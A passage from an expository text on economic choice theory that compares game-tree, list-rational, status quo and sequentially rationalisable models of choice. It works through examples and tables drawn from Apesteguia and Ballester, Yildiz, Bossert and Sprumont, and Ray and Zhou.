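The same reasoning shows that an asymmetric relation can do more than a linear one only at a node with at least two options on each side, since a cycle needs that many. If one side has a single option, we can rank the options that beat it above it and the others below. Apesteguia and Ballester's 2013 definition allows asymmetric relations, and the four-cycle example proves that this version of the model generates strictly more choice functions than Xu and Zhou's. Apesteguia and Ballester credit this result to Sean Horan.

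Of the 864 types of choice function on four options, Giarlotta and colleagues count 11 that satisfy both of Xu and Zhou's conditions. Dropping divergence consistency raises the count to 12, and the additional type is the four-cycle example.

### Comparing similar options first

We can also describe a tree as a way of grouping options by similarity. Someone choosing a meal might first divide the dishes into those with meat and those without, then the meat dishes into beef and chicken. Apesteguia and Ballester call a collection of such groups a **nested similarity structure** if, whenever two groups overlap, one contains the other.

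A route **respects** the structure if, for any two classes with no option in common, every pair within either class comes before every pair with one option from each. A person who follows such a route compares beef dishes with each other, and chicken dishes with each other, before comparing beef with chicken.

The published proof lists only the classes below decision nodes, but each option should also count as a class of its own. In the tree (1, (2, 3)), the classes below decision nodes are {2, 3} and the full set. These overlap, so every route would respect them, even though the tree requires comparing 2 with 3 before either is compared with 1.

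Apesteguia and Ballester show in Theorem 3 that a game tree with asymmetric relations generates a choice function exactly when the function fits every route that respects some nested similarity structure. For the market-entry tree, the classes are {1} and {2, 3}, and only the two routes that start with {2, 3}, out of six, respect them. For the venues, each town is a class, so a route that respects the classes must put {x₁, x₂} and {y₁, y₂} before the other four pairs. This leaves 2 × 24 = 48 routes out of 720. Other routes may fit as well. In the venue example 96 do, because some comparisons between towns can come early without changing any choice.

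### From trees to routes and back

The proof that a tree's choices fit these routes treats the options below each node as a class. Let {x, y} be the first pair on a respecting route that lies in the menu. No other member of the menu can be below the node where the paths to x and y split. If z were there, say on the same side as x, then x and z would be in a class that does not contain y, and the route would have put {x, z} before {x, y}. Backward induction therefore compares only x and y at that node and eliminates the loser. Removing the loser from the menu leaves the outcome unchanged, so the choices fit the route.

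For the converse, we build a tree from the classes. We split X into a largest class with at least two options, other than X itself, and everything outside it. We then split each part in the same way. If no such class is left, we can separate any two options from the rest. The pairwise choices give the relation at each node. A route that visits lower nodes of this tree before higher ones respects the original classes, so the choice function fits it. By the argument above, the tree's choices fit it too. A route and a set of pairwise winners determine the choice from every menu, so the tree generates the original choice function.

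The theorem makes the model less psychologically demanding than it looks. Backward induction assumes that whoever moves first can foresee later choices, so the man at his desk has to know that he will give in to the cake. But someone who compares the two café dishes first, and then compares the winner with lunch at his desk, makes the same choices without predicting anything. We could not tell from the choices alone whether he is planning around his weakness or comparing similar things first.

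It also follows that every game-tree choice function is sequentially rationalisable. For any tree, we can list the pairs from the lowest nodes upwards, which gives a route that respects the tree's classes. The choice function fits that route, and fitting one route is equivalent to sequential rationalisability. In the venue example, the list of rationales could start with y₁ ≻ y₂, continue with x₂ ≻ x₁, and end with the four comparisons at the root. The last rationale contains the cycle of four, but this is harmless because the first two rationales leave at most one x and one y to compare.

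### A route that no tree can follow

The converse fails because some sequentially rationalisable choice functions do not come from a game tree, as Apesteguia and Ballester showed in 2008 with the four-cycle example. Their argument works only if the nodes have linear orders, so they needed another example when they allowed asymmetric relations.

It has the same pairwise choices as the Weak WARP example, where 1 beats 2 and 3, 2 beats 3 and 4, 3 beats 4, and 4 beats 1. From the larger menus, the choices are:

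- 1 from {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4};
- 2 from {2, 3, 4};
- 4 from {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4}.

The two cycles of three again determine the tree. Since 4 wins from {1, 2, 4}, it branches off from 1 and 2. Since 1 wins from {1, 3, 4}, it branches off from 3 and 4. The tree must be ((1, 2), (3, 4)). From the full set, 1 and 3 reach the root and 1 wins, but the specified choice is 4. Weak separability itself fails here, so allowing other relations at the nodes would not help.

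The route {2, 3}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {2, 4}, {1, 4}, {1, 3} generates all these choices. From the full set, 2 eliminates 3, 1 eliminates 2, and 4 eliminates 1. Option 4 survives only because 2 eliminates 3 before 3 is compared with 4. In the tree, 2 and 3 are on opposite sides of the root, so 3 is always compared with 4 before it can be compared with 2.

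## Choice from a list and choice with a status quo

The simplest game trees split off one option at every node. Solving such a tree backwards amounts to running down a list: the person compares the first two available options, compares the winner with the next one, and carries on to the end. Yildiz (2016), in *List-rationalizable choice*, studies the choice functions that arise in this way. A choice function c is **list-rational** if there is a linear order over the options, the list, such that

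c(A) = c({c(A \ {x}), x})

for every menu A with at least two options, where x is the last member of A on the list. The pairwise choices can follow any pattern, but the list must be the same for every menu. Apesteguia and Ballester introduced the same property in 2008 under the name agenda rationalisability.

Suppose 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. The choice from all three then depends only on which option comes last.

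| Last on the list | First comparison | Second comparison | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 beats 3 | 1 beats 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 beats 1 | 2 beats 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 beats 2 | 3 beats 1 | 3 |

Moving an option later in the list never hurts it. An option that wins from its old position beats both the current winner it meets there and the option that comes next. If we swap it with that next option, it meets whichever of those two wins their comparison, and it beats either. The move can help only if the menu contains a cycle, because otherwise one option beats all the others and wins from any position.

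### The list as a tree and as a route

A list becomes a tree if the last option branches off at the root, the second-last at the next node, and so on until the first two options share the lowest node. The tree (3, (1, (2, 4))) from the Weak WARP example corresponds to the list 2, 4, 1, 3. Every node has a single option on one side, so a linear order can always reproduce the comparisons at that node. Every list-rational choice function is therefore game-tree rationalisable, even in Xu and Zhou's stricter sense. Yildiz describes a game of this kind in which two players successively decide whether to stop, ending the game with a particular option, or to continue. The list reverses the order in which the options appear in the game.

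A list also gives a route. We start with the pairs that contain the first option, in list order, then take the remaining pairs that contain the second, and so on. For the list 2, 4, 1, 3, the route is {2, 4}, {2, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 1}, {4, 3}, {1, 3}. The first available pair always consists of the menu's first two options in list order. After the loser is eliminated, the next pair consists of the winner and the menu's next option. Apesteguia and Ballester use this ordering of pairs to prove that every such choice function is sequentially rationalisable.

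### Remembering one option at a time

Someone who views flats one after another and can remember only one at a time has to decide after each viewing whether to replace the flat she remembers with the new one. Yildiz motivates the model with a decision maker who has a single memory cell, and cites Yuval Salant's argument that no other procedure works with just one. He also cites Russo and Rosen's view that people compare options this way to reduce the load on short-term memory.

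In an experiment by Wendy Liu and Itamar Simonson, which Yildiz also reports, some participants saw ten products together and picked the one that interested them most. Others went through a list of the same products, keeping a current favourite. Of those who followed the list, 45% said they would buy the product they had picked, compared with 34% of those who saw the products together. Because the experimenters guided participants along the list, the result doesn't show whether people would choose this way unprompted.

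In Yildiz's model, the observer does not see the list, which may differ from the order in which the options appear. A shopper might start with a familiar product or group similar products together, wherever they are on the shelf.

### Yildiz's test for a hidden list

We can infer parts of the list from how choices change when an option is added. Suppose y comes after x on the list, and let S be a menu that contains x but not y. Adding y to S changes nothing before the person reaches x, and afterwards x must beat one more option. So x wins from S ∪ {y} exactly when x wins from S and x beats y.

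If this fails for some S, then x must come after y. Yildiz then says that x is **revealed to follow** y. There are three ways for it to fail:

- x wins from S ∪ {y}, although y beats x;
- x wins from S ∪ {y}, although it does not win from S;
- x wins from S and beats y, but does not win from S ∪ {y}.

A choice function is list-rational exactly when this relation is acyclic, and the lists that fit are exactly the linear orders that agree with it. As just shown, any list that fits must agree with the relation, so the relation cannot contain a cycle if such a list exists. Conversely, suppose a linear order agrees with the relation, and let x be the last member of a menu A in that order. No other member of A is revealed to follow x, so another member y wins from A exactly when it wins from A \ {x} and beats x. The choice from A is therefore the winner from A \ {x} if that winner beats x, and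 x otherwise, as the definition of list-rational choice requires.

In the Weak WARP example, the test finds four comparisons.

| Conclusion | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| 1 follows 2 | 1 wins from {1, 2, 4} but not from {1, 4} |
| 1 follows 4 | 1 wins from {1, 2, 4}, although 4 beats 1 |
| 3 follows 1 | 3 wins from {1, 3, 4}, although 1 beats 3 |
| 3 follows 4 | 3 wins from {1, 3, 4} but not from {1, 3} |

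Only the lists 2, 4, 1, 3 and 4, 2, 1, 3 agree with all four. No choices could distinguish between these two lists, because the first two options on any list are compared with each other first, whatever their order. For a rational choice function the relation is empty, so every list fits.

The middle type fails the test. Option 2 follows option 1 because 2 wins from {1, 2, 3} although 1 beats it. But 1 also follows 2, because 1 beats 2 and wins from {1, 3} but does not win from {1, 2, 3}.

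With ten options, there are 90 ordered pairs and 256 menus S for each, so the test takes 23,040 checks. I find this test more informative than Reducibility, because each check involves a single pair and a single menu, and we learn something definite about the person's list from each failure.

Yildiz derives the test from a more general one for choices that vary from one occasion to the next, where the list is fixed but the comparisons are random. In that version, x follows y if the probability of choosing x from S ∪ {y} is not the product of the probability of choosing x from S and the probability that x beats y. He applies the model to an example from Gerard Debreu. A listener chooses among two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony and a Debussy suite, and is equally likely to pick either member of any pair. It seems natural for her to pick the Debussy half the time when choosing from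 all three, and each Beethoven recording a quarter of the time. The model gives these probabilities if the Debussy comes last on her list, because it then has to win only one comparison. If it came first, she would pick it only a quarter of the time.

Yildiz calls the advantage of a late position a recency effect and cites evidence of similar effects in figure skating and a music competition. The comparison is loose because, without randomness, a late position helps only when there is a cycle, whereas judges might favour late performers even if their pairwise judgements were consistent.

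### Voting on alternatives in sequence

Parliaments often work through a list too. Under the amendment procedure, used in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and other countries, members vote between the first two alternatives on the agenda, then between the winner and the third, and so on. If everyone votes sincerely, the majority's choices are list-rational, with the agenda as the list.

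Most European parliaments instead use the successive procedure. Members vote on whether to accept each alternative in turn until they accept one. If they reject all but the last, they adopt the last without a vote. Apesteguia and colleagues use a known result that strategic voters under this procedure reach the same outcome as sincere voters under the amendment procedure with the agenda reversed.

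Suppose majorities prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and the agenda for successive voting is 1, 3, 2. Members can foresee that if they reject 1, they will also reject 3 and end up with 2. They are therefore choosing between 1 and 2, and a majority accepts 1. Sincere amendment voting on the agenda 2, 3, 1 also gives 1. In both cases, the voting tree has 1 on one branch and the other two candidates on the other. Trick remarks in *Small Binary Voting Trees* that this tree is obviously biased, since each of the other candidates must beat both rivals to win.

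Apesteguia and colleagues characterise strategic successive voting by three conditions on a rule that covers all menus and all voters' preferences. The rule must select any alternative that beats all the others, and it must satisfy Division Consistency, their counterpart of weak separability. Every menu must also have an alternative that wins every cycle of three it belongs to. They suggest that this alternative might be the status quo.

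The equivalence does not hold for strategic voters under the amendment procedure. With the agenda 2, 3, 1, they foresee that 1 would beat 2 in the final vote but lose to 3. Their first-round vote is therefore a choice between 1 and 3. The majority that prefers 3 to 1 votes for 3, and 3 wins. The tree for this vote has 1 at two end points.

### A status quo that the observer does not see

Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok's model of status quo bias assumes that we know which option, if any, is the status quo in each decision. Apesteguia and Ballester adapt it to ordinary choice functions, where the status quo is part of a procedure we don't observe. The person has a linear order ≻ over X, a status quo d, and a set Q of options, all ranked above d, that can displace it. She chooses as follows.

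1. If d is not on the menu, she picks the best available option under ≻.
2. If d is on the menu but no member of Q is, she keeps d.
3. If d and at least one member of Q are on the menu, she gives up d. In the **extreme** form, she picks the best available member of Q. In the **weak** form, she picks the best available option other than d.

Suppose a woman has a job, d, and may receive two offers, a post abroad, a, and a post in her own city, b. She ranks a above b and both above d. But while she has a job, moving abroad seems too big a step, so she would leave d only for b.

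| Menu | Extreme form | Weak form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {a, b} | a | a |
| {b, d} | b | b |
| {a, d} | d | d |
| {a, b, d} | b | a |

Her pairwise choices form a cycle, since a beats b, b beats d and d beats a. When both offers arrive, in the extreme form she considers only b, the offer that beats d, and takes it. In the weak form, she leaves d because b beats it, and then takes a, the better offer. In both forms, she keeps d only if it beats everything else on the menu. The bias therefore lies entirely in her pairwise choices, where d beats some options that she ranks above it.

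The status quo cannot always be identified from the choices. In the cycle type, where 1 is chosen over 2, 2 over 3, 3 over 1, and 1 from all three, the status quo could be 2 in the extreme form or 3 in the weak form. The arbitrator who discards dominated allocations before picking the fairest makes the same choices without a status quo. Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022), in *On the number of non-isomorphic choices on four elements*, find six types of status quo choice on four options, one of them rational. Each form generates four of the five irrational types, so three fit both forms.

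This limits what we can learn from the model about real status quo bias. People with this bias value an option more when it is the status quo, so the natural test is to change the status quo and see whether their choices change. A single choice function has no such variation, because d is the status quo in every menu that contains it.

### Star-shaped similarity classes

Apesteguia and Ballester describe status quo choice in terms of routes, as they do for game trees, but group the options differently. A similarity structure is **centred** if each class has one or two members and all the two-member classes share one option, the centre. Lines drawn between the members of each pair then form a star. The published definition requires a common centre only when there are more than two pairs, but the proof requires one for two pairs as well. Without this requirement, the two towns in the venue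 example would form a centred structure, although no status quo can explain those choices.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove in Theorem 2 that a choice function is a status quo choice, in either form, exactly when it fits every route that respects some centred structure. As with game trees, these routes compare options within a class before comparing options across separate classes.

The centre is d. In the extreme form, d forms a class with each option that cannot displace it, and each member of Q is a class of its own. In the weak form, d forms a class with each member of Q, and each other option is a class of its own. In the job example, the extreme form first compares d with a, which eliminates a, and b then beats d. The weak form first compares d with b, which eliminates d, and a then beats b.

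Every respecting route works. The order of comparisons can matter only on menus that contain d, some members of Q and some options outside Q, because her choices on every other kind of menu follow a single ranking. In the extreme form, d is compared with the options outside Q before it is compared with members of Q, and each outside option is compared with d before it is compared with any member of Q. The first available pair is therefore either d and an outside option, which d eliminates, or two options from the same group, which eliminates the worse one. Neither comparison removes the best member of Q. In the weak form, the first available pair is either d and a member of Q, which eliminates d, or again two options from the same group. The best option other than d survives, and so does at least one member of Q if d is still there.

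For the converse, suppose c fits every route that respects a star with centre d. These routes can put the pairs that do not contain d in any order, so choices from menus without d must be rational, which gives the ranking. Let Q be the set of options that beat d. Any cycle of three must consist of d, one option paired with d and one unpaired option, because otherwise different routes could produce different choices from the same cycle. Apesteguia and Ballester show that the member that beats d is either unpaired in every such cycle, which gives the extreme form, or paired in every one, which gives the weak form.

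### Every status quo choice comes from a list

Apesteguia and Ballester deduce from Theorem 2 that every status quo choice comes from a game tree. A direct argument shows that a list is enough. Put d first, and then:

- in the extreme form, the options outside Q, followed by the members of Q;
- in the weak form, the members of Q, followed by the options outside Q.

The order within each group does not matter. If d is not on the menu, all comparisons follow ≻, so the best option wins. If d is on the menu but no member of Q is, d beats every other option and wins. Suppose d and some members of Q are both on the menu. On the extreme list, d eliminates every option outside Q and then loses to the first available member of Q, and the best available member of Q wins. On the weak list, d loses at once to a member of Q, and the remaining comparisons follow ≻, so the best option other than d wins.

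In the job example, the lists are d, a, b for the extreme form and d, b, a for the weak form. Swapping the two offers changes her choice from b to a. Not every list-rational choice function is a status quo choice, since only six of the ten list-rational types on four options are.

### Every status quo choice is also a rational shortlist method

Not every list-rational choice function comes from two rationales, as the Weak WARP example shows, but every status quo choice does.

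| Form | First rationale | Second rationale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme | d above every option outside Q | the ranking ≻ |
| Weak | every member of Q above d | d at the top, then the other options in the order ≻ |

If d is not on the menu, the first rationale removes nothing and the second selects the best option under ≻. If d is on the menu, then in the extreme form the first rationale removes every other option outside Q, and the second selects the best available member of Q, or d if there is none. In the weak form, the first rationale removes d if any member of Q is available, and the second selects the best remaining option. If no member of Q is available, d survives the first stage and is selected at the second.

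In both forms, the first rationale is transitive and the second is a linear order, so status quo choice also satisfies Au and Kawai's stricter requirements. The second rationale can differ from the person's own ranking. In the weak form, it ranks the woman's current job above both offers, although she ranks it below them. An economist who treated the second rationale as her real preference would wrongly conclude that either offer would make her worse off.

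## Game trees in which an option appears more than once

In many games, different sequences of moves lead to the same outcome. In amendment voting, for example, the last of three alternatives appears at two end points of the tree. Xu and Zhou allowed each option only one end point. They noted without proof that trees without this restriction generate every choice function on three options, and they left the general case open.

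Bossert and Sprumont (2013) showed that game trees can generate every choice function on a finite set of options if an option can appear at any number of end points. For each choice function, they construct a finite tree with a linear order at each node. To find the choice from a menu, we prune every end point whose option is not on the menu and apply backward induction to the remaining tree.

### A compromise that wins only when both extremes are available

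We can read Bossert and Sprumont's tree for the bottom type as a game between two flatmates planning an evening out. The options are the opera (1), a football match (2) and a film (3). Eva ranks them 1 ≻ 3 ≻ 2, and Finn ranks them in reverse, 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1.

- Eva moves first. She either lets Finn choose between the opera and the football, or passes.
- If she passes, Finn either chooses between the opera and the film himself, or lets Eva choose between the opera and the football.

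The tree has six end points, three for the opera, two for the football and one for the film. The table shows the solution, working backwards from the end points.

| Menu | Eva doesn't pass: Finn picks from 1 and 2 | Eva passes: Finn picks from 1 and 3 | Eva passes: Eva picks from 1 and 2 | Result if Eva passes | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {1, 2} | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
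| {2, 3} | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If the film isn't showing, Eva passes, because both of Finn's moves then lead to the opera. If there is no football match, she doesn't pass, and Finn has to take the opera. If there is no opera, Finn gets his football match whatever Eva does. When all three are available, they see the film if Eva passes and football if she doesn't, so she passes. The film is therefore chosen when all three options are available, but not when it is paired with either of the others.

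This cannot happen in a tree where each option has only one end point. Here the opera has three. It beats each of the other options in pairs, but from the full menu it loses to the football at the first end point and to the film at the second. At the third it beats the football, but Finn then chooses the film over it. If either the football or the film is missing, the opera survives from at least one end point and reaches Eva at the root.

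### A tree for one departure

The general proof starts with the linear order that agrees with the choice function on as many menus as possible, and numbers the options so that this order is 1 ≻ 2 ≻ … ≻ n. The degree of irrationality, as Bossert and Sprumont call it, is the number of menus on which the choice function departs from this order. It is the same as Houtman and Maks's count of the choices we would have to change. All three irrational types on three options have degree one. In the flatmates' case, the only departure is on the full menu, where the flatmates choose 3 instead of 1.

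Suppose first that the only departure is on the full set, where the choice is some option b instead of 1. The flatmates' tree generalises as follows.

- For each option j other than 1, one node offers only 1 and j, and the player there prefers j.
- Another node offers every option except b, to a player with the original order.
- A player who ranks 1 last, and the rest in the original order, chooses between the result of that node and the result of the contest between 1 and b.
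- At the root, a player who ranks 1 first, b second and the rest in the original order chooses between that player's result and the results of the other contests.

In Bossert and Sprumont's version, a chain of nodes with the same ranking replaces this root, and the outcome is the same.

When the full set is available, 1 either loses its earlier contests or gets through to the node where the player ranks it last, and b defeats it there. So 1 never reaches the root, and b wins. If 1 is available but some other option is missing, 1 has no opponent in one of its contests, so it reaches the root and wins. If 1 is missing, the player who ranks it last uses the original order to compare b with the best of the other available options. If b is better, it wins at the root. Otherwise b is eliminated, and the player at the root chooses among the rest by the original order.

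Now suppose the choice differs from the best option only on a smaller menu D, where a is best but b is chosen. We build the same kind of tree for D and add three moves above it. The three players who make these moves all use the original order except for where they put b.

1. A player who ranks b last chooses between the result of the tree for D and any available options outside D.
2. A player who ranks b first chooses between that result and a.
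3. A player who uses the original order throughout chooses between that result and b.

For example, suppose there are four options and the only departure is the choice of 3 from {1, 2, 3}. The flatmates' tree goes at the bottom, and option 4 comes in at the first added move.

| Menu | Flatmates' tree | After comparison with 4 | After comparison with 1 | After comparison with 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
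| {1, 2, 3} | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| {2, 3, 4} | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {3, 4} | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The first added move eliminates 3 whenever 4 is available, so the departure on {1, 2, 3} does not carry over to the full set. The second added move reinstates 1. Without the third, 4 would be chosen from {3, 4} instead of 3, the correct choice.

### Joining two trees under a new root

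Suppose a choice function c has k ≥ 2 departures, and that we can already build trees for functions with fewer. Let C and D be two of the departing menus. Let c₁ agree with c everywhere except on C, where it picks the best option in the original order, and define c₂ the same way for D. Both functions have fewer than k departures, so each has a tree. We put the two trees under a new root.

On any menu other than C and D, both trees give the choice we want, so the player at the root has nothing to decide. On C, the first tree gives the best member and the second gives c(C). On D, the first tree gives c(D) and the second gives the best member. The player at the root therefore needs a linear order that ranks c(C) above the best member of C, and c(D) above the best member of D.

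Two comparisons can conflict only if they rank the same pair in opposite ways, and Bossert and Sprumont show that this never happens. If it did, c(C) would be the best member of D and c(D) the best member of C. But in the original order, c(C) is below the best member of C and c(D) is below the best member of D, so each would be below the other, which is impossible.

A more direct argument uses the reverse of the original order. Whenever c departs from the original order, it picks something worse than the best available option, so the reverse order always ranks c's choice above that option. Suppose the original order is 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4, and c departs from it twice, picking 3 from {1, 2, 3} and 2 from the full set. The first tree handles only the departure on the full set, and the second handles only the one on {1, 2, 3}. Each tree has nine end points.

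| Menu | First tree | Second tree | Choice at the root, with 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| {2, 3, 4} | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Joining trees two at a time doubles the number of single-departure trees with each extra departure, so 20 departures would take 2¹⁹ of them, more than half a million. With the upside-down order, we can instead attach all the single-departure trees to one root. On each menu, at most one of these trees gives an option other than the best, and the root selects that option, so 20 trees are enough for 20 departures.

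### Ties, chance and infinite sets

Rehbeck (2014), in *Every choice correspondence is backwards-induction rationalizable*, extends the theorem to people who may find several options on a menu equally acceptable, by letting the players be indifferent between options. Li and Tang (2017), in *Every random choice rule is backwards-induction rationalizable*, extend it to random choice. If the players' preferences vary at random, these trees can produce any pattern of choice probabilities across menus.

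Ma (2024), in *Backwards-induction rationalizability of choice functions over an arbitrary set*, considers sets of options that may be infinite. Induction on the number of departures fails there, since a person may depart from every order on infinitely many menus, but the version with a single root still works. By the well-ordering theorem, there is a linear order in which every menu, even an infinite one, has a best member. We give each departing menu its own tree and attach all the trees to a root with the order reversed. A reversed order may have no best option on an infinite menu, but at most two options ever have to be compared at the root. Some nodes have infinitely many branches, but no play of the game lasts longer than seven moves.

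### What the theorem means for game trees

If we see only outcomes and can choose the tree freely, backward induction has no testable content. Weak separability and divergence consistency, the two conditions in Xu and Zhou's theorem, therefore come entirely from the rule that each option appears at only one end point. Bossert and Sprumont call this rule "rather particular". I think it suits someone who groups similar dishes together, but is hard to defend for bargaining or voting, where people can reach the same outcome by several paths.

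Game trees in which an option appears more than once can generate every choice function, even though the tree and all the players' rankings stay the same for every menu. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler's model with several rankings also fits every choice function, but in that model the ranking may change with the menu. Fixing the order of elimination therefore does not by itself restrict behaviour if an eliminated option can return.

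The partygoer who visits a third host to avoid taking sides between two friends makes the same choices as Eva and Finn. Their game tree therefore fits her choices exactly, although no player in it is trying to avoid taking sides. Bossert and Sprumont compare their result with the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem in general equilibrium theory. Under that theorem, a group of rational consumers can have almost any pattern of total demand.

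Limiting the size of the tree would again rule out some choice functions. With ten options and at most 80 end points, an average of up to eight per option, multiplying the numbers of possible shapes, labels and rankings gives fewer than 10⁶⁴⁶ trees. There are about 10⁶⁸⁹ choice functions on ten options, so even trees this large generate fewer than one in 10⁴² of them. The theorem depends on letting trees grow with the number of departures to be explained.

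### When the observer can see the tree

Another way to restore content is to observe the game itself. In *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences*, Ray and Zhou (2000) assume that we know the tree and who moves at each node, but not the players' preferences. We can remove any set of end points and see where play then ends. They prove that subgame perfect equilibrium explains all these outcomes exactly when three conditions hold.

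- **Acyclicity.** When only two end points remain, the player who moves where their paths separate reveals a preference between them. No player's revealed preferences form a cycle.
- **Internal consistency.** If play passes through a node on its way to an end point, play that starts at that node leads to the same end point.
- **Subgame consistency.** Let u be the outcome of play from some node, and v the outcome that would follow a different move there. If only u and v remain, the outcome is u.

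To prove that the conditions are sufficient, Ray and Zhou extend each player's revealed preferences to a linear order, which is possible because those preferences are acyclic. They then check that no player can gain by deviating. Internal consistency reduces a deviation further along the path to the same problem at a later node, so they only need to check one move at a time. Subgame consistency rules out a gain from any such move.

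Their examples use a tree of the same shape as the market-entry game, so we can relabel the outcomes as before, with 1 for staying out, 2 for a price war and 3 for cooperation.

| Case | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | Condition violated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | None |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Subgame consistency |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Internal consistency |
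| D | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Acyclicity, if one player moves at both nodes |

Case A is the game with the aggressive incumbent. In case B, the entrant stays out even though entry would lead to a price war, which it prefers to staying out. In case C, the incumbent starts a price war after entry, although it cooperates when entry is the only possible first move. Case C is of the cycle type, so it fits some tree with one end point per option, but not this tree. Case D is possible with two separate firms but not with a single player, whose preferences would have to be cyclic.

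There are 24 choice functions on three options, and how many of them we can rule out depends heavily on what we know about the tree.

| What the observer knows | Choice functions that fit |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the tree | 24 |
| Each option has one end point | 12 |
| The market-entry tree, with two players | 8 |
| The market-entry tree, with one player at both nodes | 6 |

An observer who can see the tree also gets more data when an option has several end points. In Eva and Finn's game, an observer who sees only outcomes has seven menus, including those with a single option. Ray and Zhou's observer can close off the opera at one end point and leave it open at another, which gives 63 versions of the game.

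Nishimura (2021), in *Revealed Preferences of Individual Players in Sequential Games*, concludes from the Bossert–Sprumont theorem that models of this kind cannot be refuted unless the structure of the game is observed. With the structure known, Nishimura tests the players one at a time. A rational player correctly predicts what the others will do after each of her moves and picks the move with the best result, but the others need not be rational. Suppose the incumbent has three possible replies to entry and chooses among them as Luce and Raiffa's diner chooses his dinner. No subgame perfect equilibrium fits the incumbent's behaviour, but the entrant could still pass the test. Ray and Snyder (2013), in *Observable Implications of Nash and Subgame-Perfect Behavior in Extensive Games*, give conditions that separate subgame perfect play from play that is only a Nash equilibrium and from play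 that is neither. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing her own plan while the others keep to theirs.

Even when we can see the tree, we cannot recover all the players' preferences. The incumbent never chooses between a price war and the entrant's staying out, so we cannot infer from its moves how it ranks the two. Ray and Zhou's test also requires the outcome of every reduced tree, which is hard to collect in an experiment. With fewer observations, their three conditions are still necessary, but Ray and Zhou think it far from obvious that the conditions would be sufficient.

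## What each model allows and forbids

Every choice with a hidden status quo comes from a list, every list is a simple game tree, and every game tree gives a route. With rational choice at the start, this makes a chain of five models, each strictly more permissive than the one before it:

rational ⊂ status quo ⊂ list-rational ⊂ game-tree rationalisable ⊂ sequentially rationalisable.

The nodes of a tree may have any asymmetric relation here, as in Apesteguia and Ballester's definition. They proved the chain of inclusions except for list-rational choice, which Yildiz showed lies inside the game-tree model. Rational shortlist methods have no single place in the chain. They include every status quo choice and are all sequentially rationalisable, but some cannot be generated by any tree, and some trees generate choices that no two rationales can.

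Giarlotta and colleagues counted the types of choice function that each model generates on four options. Each type has 24 relabellings, which gives the last column below. The game-tree row includes the four-cycle example, which needs an asymmetric relation at the root.

| Model | Functions on three options | Functions on four options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | 6 | 24 |
| Status quo | 12 | 144 |
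| List-rational | 12 | 240 |
| Rational shortlist method | 12 | 264 |
| Game tree | 12 | 288 |
| Sequentially rationalisable | 12 | 360 |
| All choice functions | 24 | 20,736 |

With three options, all the models except rational choice generate the same choice functions, which are the rational and cycle types. Someone who observes choices from only three options can therefore reject all of these models together, but cannot distinguish a shortlist from a status quo or a list.

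### Twelve functions with the same pairwise choices

Apart from relabelling, the pairwise choices from four options have four possible patterns. In three of these, the choices form a linear order, or three options form a cycle and the fourth either beats them all or loses to them all. In these three patterns, every model in the table except rational choice generates the same functions.

All the disagreements therefore come from the remaining pattern, in which a cycle runs through all four options. The Weak WARP example has this pattern: 1 beats 2 and 3, 2 beats 3 and 4, 3 beats 4, and 4 beats 1. Every route gives 1 from {1, 2, 3} and 2 from {2, 3, 4}, because each beats both other options in the menu. Only the choices from {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4} can vary, and routes can produce 12 combinations of them.

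| | {1,2,4} | {1,3,4} | {1,2,3,4} | Status quo | List | Tree | Shortlist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| C | 1 | 4 | 1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| E | 2 | 1 | 2 | no | no | no | no |
| F | 2 | 3 | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| G | 2 | 4 | 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
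| H | 4 | 1 | 1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| J | 4 | 1 | 4 | no | no | no | no |
| K | 4 | 3 | 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| L | 4 | 3 | 4 | no | no | no | yes |
| M | 4 | 4 | 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Row B is the Weak WARP example, which Apesteguia and Ballester call c₃. Row J is their c₄, the function with a route but no tree. Row C is the four-cycle example with new labels.

### A list without a status quo

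The list 2, 4, 1, 3 generates row B, but no status quo does. Row B has two cycles of three, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4}. Under either form of the status quo model, choices among the options other than the status quo follow a single ranking, so every cycle of three must contain the status quo.

Neither the extreme nor the weak form can generate these choices, because each would need two different status quos. In the extreme form, the winner of a cycle is the member that beats the status quo. Option 1 wins from {1, 2, 4} and beats 2, so the status quo would have to be 2. But 3 wins from {1, 3, 4} and beats 4, so the status quo would also have to be 4. In the weak form, the status quo is the member that beats the winner, which would be 4 in {1, 2, 4} and 1 in {1, 3, 4}.

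Rows D, G and K all fail because a status quo has to settle every cycle at once, whereas a list can settle each cycle separately through the positions of that cycle's members.

### A tree that is not a list

On a list, the winner of a cycle of three must come after the other two members. In row H, 4 wins from {1, 2, 4}, so 4 must come after 1. But 1 wins from {1, 3, 4}, so 1 must also come after 4, which is impossible on any list.

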